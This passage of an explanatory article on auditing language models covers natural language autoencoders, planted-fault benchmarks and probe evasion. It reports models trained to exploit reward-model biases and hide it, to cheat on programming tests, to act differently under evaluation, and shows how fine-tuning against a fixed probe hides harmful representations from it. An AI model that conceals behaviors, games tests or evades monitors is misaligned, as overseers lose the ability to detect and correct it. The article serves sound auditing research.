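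Starting from readable summaries makes such an extreme case unlikely, but there is evidence of a milder gap. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar tool. The tool's explanations were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than the tool.

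More training doesn't reliably solve this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether explanations reveal that a misleading hint has influenced a model or that the model has invented something. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that invented claims and bad writing increased. They reduced the increase by training the reconstructor to predict the whole range of activations that could fit an explanation.

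It seems sensible to use NLAs to suggest explanations and other tools to test them. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) checks explanations one claim at a time against newly fitted linear probes. An auditor could do the same for the few claims that matter, if someone can label examples of them.

### Searching for planted behaviors

Researchers can also test auditing tools on models in which they planted faults. For one test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented research paper. The paper listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them.

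Auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had a dictionary. That is a large improvement, but most attempts with an NLA still failed.

The arrangement also favored the NLA in some ways. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained information from the invented paper. A developer auditing its own model could realistically do the same, but would have to make a new NLA for each model. The results also depended on which layer the NLA read, and in a real audit nobody would know in advance which one to choose. When an NLA read activations two thirds of the way through the model, its output named individual biases but didn't mention reward models.

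In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of tools. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. They taught each behavior with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behavior, and one correct guess counted as a success.

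| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated writing of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need activations. In each, a second model writes varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that used activations helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confession, these tools made results slightly worse.

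These tests used the dictionary Goodfire released for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. It gave little benefit overall, but in one group of models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, it raised the investigator's successes from one in 16 attempts to eight by showing active directions for AI policy. The dictionary was made for the original Llama, and the models being investigated were fine-tuned versions, so outdated labels may explain part of the poor result.

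Honesty steering created false leads because models often admitted to faults they didn't have. A confession from a steered model is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor can find the same fault without steering. Steering has worked better when researchers knew how the model should behave. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program expects) to Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. A steering vector made it act during tests as it would in ordinary use. An auditor of a real model usually doesn't know in advance how the model should behave, so the same change in behavior would prove less.

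The investigator, Haiku, also made poor use of some useful evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the dictionary showed directions for the format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Much stronger models are now available, so *AuditBench* probably understates what a current investigator could do with the same readings.

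These results weaken the argument that auditors always need activations, but they don't show that prompts are enough. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning may make planted behaviors easier to find than faults that develop during ordinary training. The success rates also measure discovery rather than proof, because every model had a planted behavior and an investigator could succeed with nine wrong guesses out of ten. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a planted behavior in a model that had none.

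### Whether a dictionary's directions are real

Someone who reports that a "deception" direction was active assumes that the dictionary found something the model itself uses. The usual tests give weak support for this assumption. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them, and compared these with ordinary dictionaries:

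| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Partly random dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions of directions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results reflect badly on the tests, but the "partly random" dictionaries could still learn a great deal. The closest results came mostly from dictionaries whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This limit lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give it a cosine of about 0.6 with something the model represents, while two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With completely fixed random directions, explained variance fell to 0.58, though some of the other scores stayed high.

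Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four dictionary designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The dictionaries found the most common directions and missed the rare ones, which matters for audits because dangerous behavior may be rare in the training text. If an audit finds no active deception direction, the dictionary may not have one. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how dictionaries are evaluated, and don't conclude that dictionaries are useless.

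A direction that appears in only one training run is also poor evidence. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on between 5 million and 50 million activations and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. They counted two directions as the same if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For one modern design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of matching directions rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the largest version's. Some looser matches paired directions with very different meanings, such as one for cancer and other medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code.

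Two dictionaries can share few directions even when only their random starting values differ. But Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the directions which changed between runs carried little of the information needed for reconstruction and lay in small groups of dimensions that the runs had in common. The runs may therefore have found much the same information and divided it up differently. An auditor could still use that information, but shouldn't rely heavily on a single numbered direction. A finding is stronger if it also appears with a second dictionary, or if a probe trained on labelled examples supports it.

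### Training against a published probe

A public probe tells a developer exactly which scores an auditor wants to see. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows what can happen when those scores become a training target. The researchers, from Zurich and Tübingen, fine-tuned models to avoid activations that a probe classified as harmful. For a linear probe, where a score above zero meant "harmful", the loss was

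loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + score)

A token added nothing to the loss once its score was −1 or lower. A second term limited how far the model's ordinary answers could change.

The experiment used Mistral-7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its tendency to refuse removed. When the probe stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero, but the models continued to help with harmful requests. Their harmfulness score never fell below 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

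The toy probe from earlier, with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, shows how this can happen. A harmful prompt at (2, 0) scores +1 and adds 2 to the loss. If training moves it to (0, 2), its score is −1 and its loss is zero. A harmless prompt at (0, −2) has the same score, so the old probe can no longer tell them apart. The information has moved to the second coordinate, where a new probe with w = (0, 1) would detect it.

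The results were much better when the researchers updated the probe after every training step. The models became less harmful and kept most of their other abilities, but they rarely refused. When asked how to make a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, which it called a "bomb dish". Many other replies were garbled, especially from Mistral, so part of the improvement came from damaging the models' ability to answer. Training Qwen3-14B for honesty raised its honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several, and its answers stayed coherent.

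New probes still separated harmful from harmless replies in the models trained with updated probes, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, AUROC was 0.98 or 0.99. The paper also reports that new probes could still detect harmfulness in models trained against a fixed probe. An auditor who trains a new probe for each audit therefore has a good chance of detecting a property that an old public probe misses.

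This is encouraging, but the main test of harmfulness used replies from a public dataset. It shows that the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text, but a probe might not catch everything harmful that the models wrote themselves. The researchers were also trying to make the models safer. A developer who wanted to hide a bad behavior could reward it while penalizing detection, which would be a harder test for probes. The researchers cite earlier work in which attacks designed to defeat activation-based defenses succeeded.

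### Secret probes and open ones

Keeping a probe secret prevents a developer from training against that exact file. It gives less protection against a developer who can guess what the auditor is looking for. For example, harmful requests are easy to collect, so the developer can train its own probe on them and will probably find a similar direction. Secrecy is more useful when the auditor has unusual examples, such as lies of a kind the developer hasn't thought to test.

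Open probes are easier to trust because other researchers can measure their false-positive rates and discover, for example, that a deception probe mainly responds to formal language. They can also check that the auditor didn't choose a probe because it gave an interesting result. If an auditor secretly tries 20 independent probes, each with a 5% chance of producing a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. A developer accused on the basis of a secret probe has no good way to find out whether this happened.

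Publishing a probe can also cause problems when nobody intends to cheat. A developer might use the probe to choose between versions of a model or to filter its training data. Either practice could gradually favor models that score well on the probe, even if nobody trains on the score directly.

The best approach is probably to keep a probe secret during an audit and release it afterwards. Before the audit, the auditor could publish fingerprints of the probe, its threshold and the labelled prompts, along with a description of the method. Afterwards the auditor could release the files so that anyone could check them against the fingerprints. If some prompts are too dangerous to publish, a second auditor could check them in confidence. The next audit would need new prompts and a new probe, which would cost money, but the auditor would need to recheck an old probe after a model update anyway.

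The old public probe would still be useful for comparison. If the new probe detects deception in the latest model and the old one doesn't, the developer may have trained against the old one, but the difference alone doesn't prove this because ordinary fine-tuning can have the same effect. Training records could help the auditor determine the cause, if the developer shares them.
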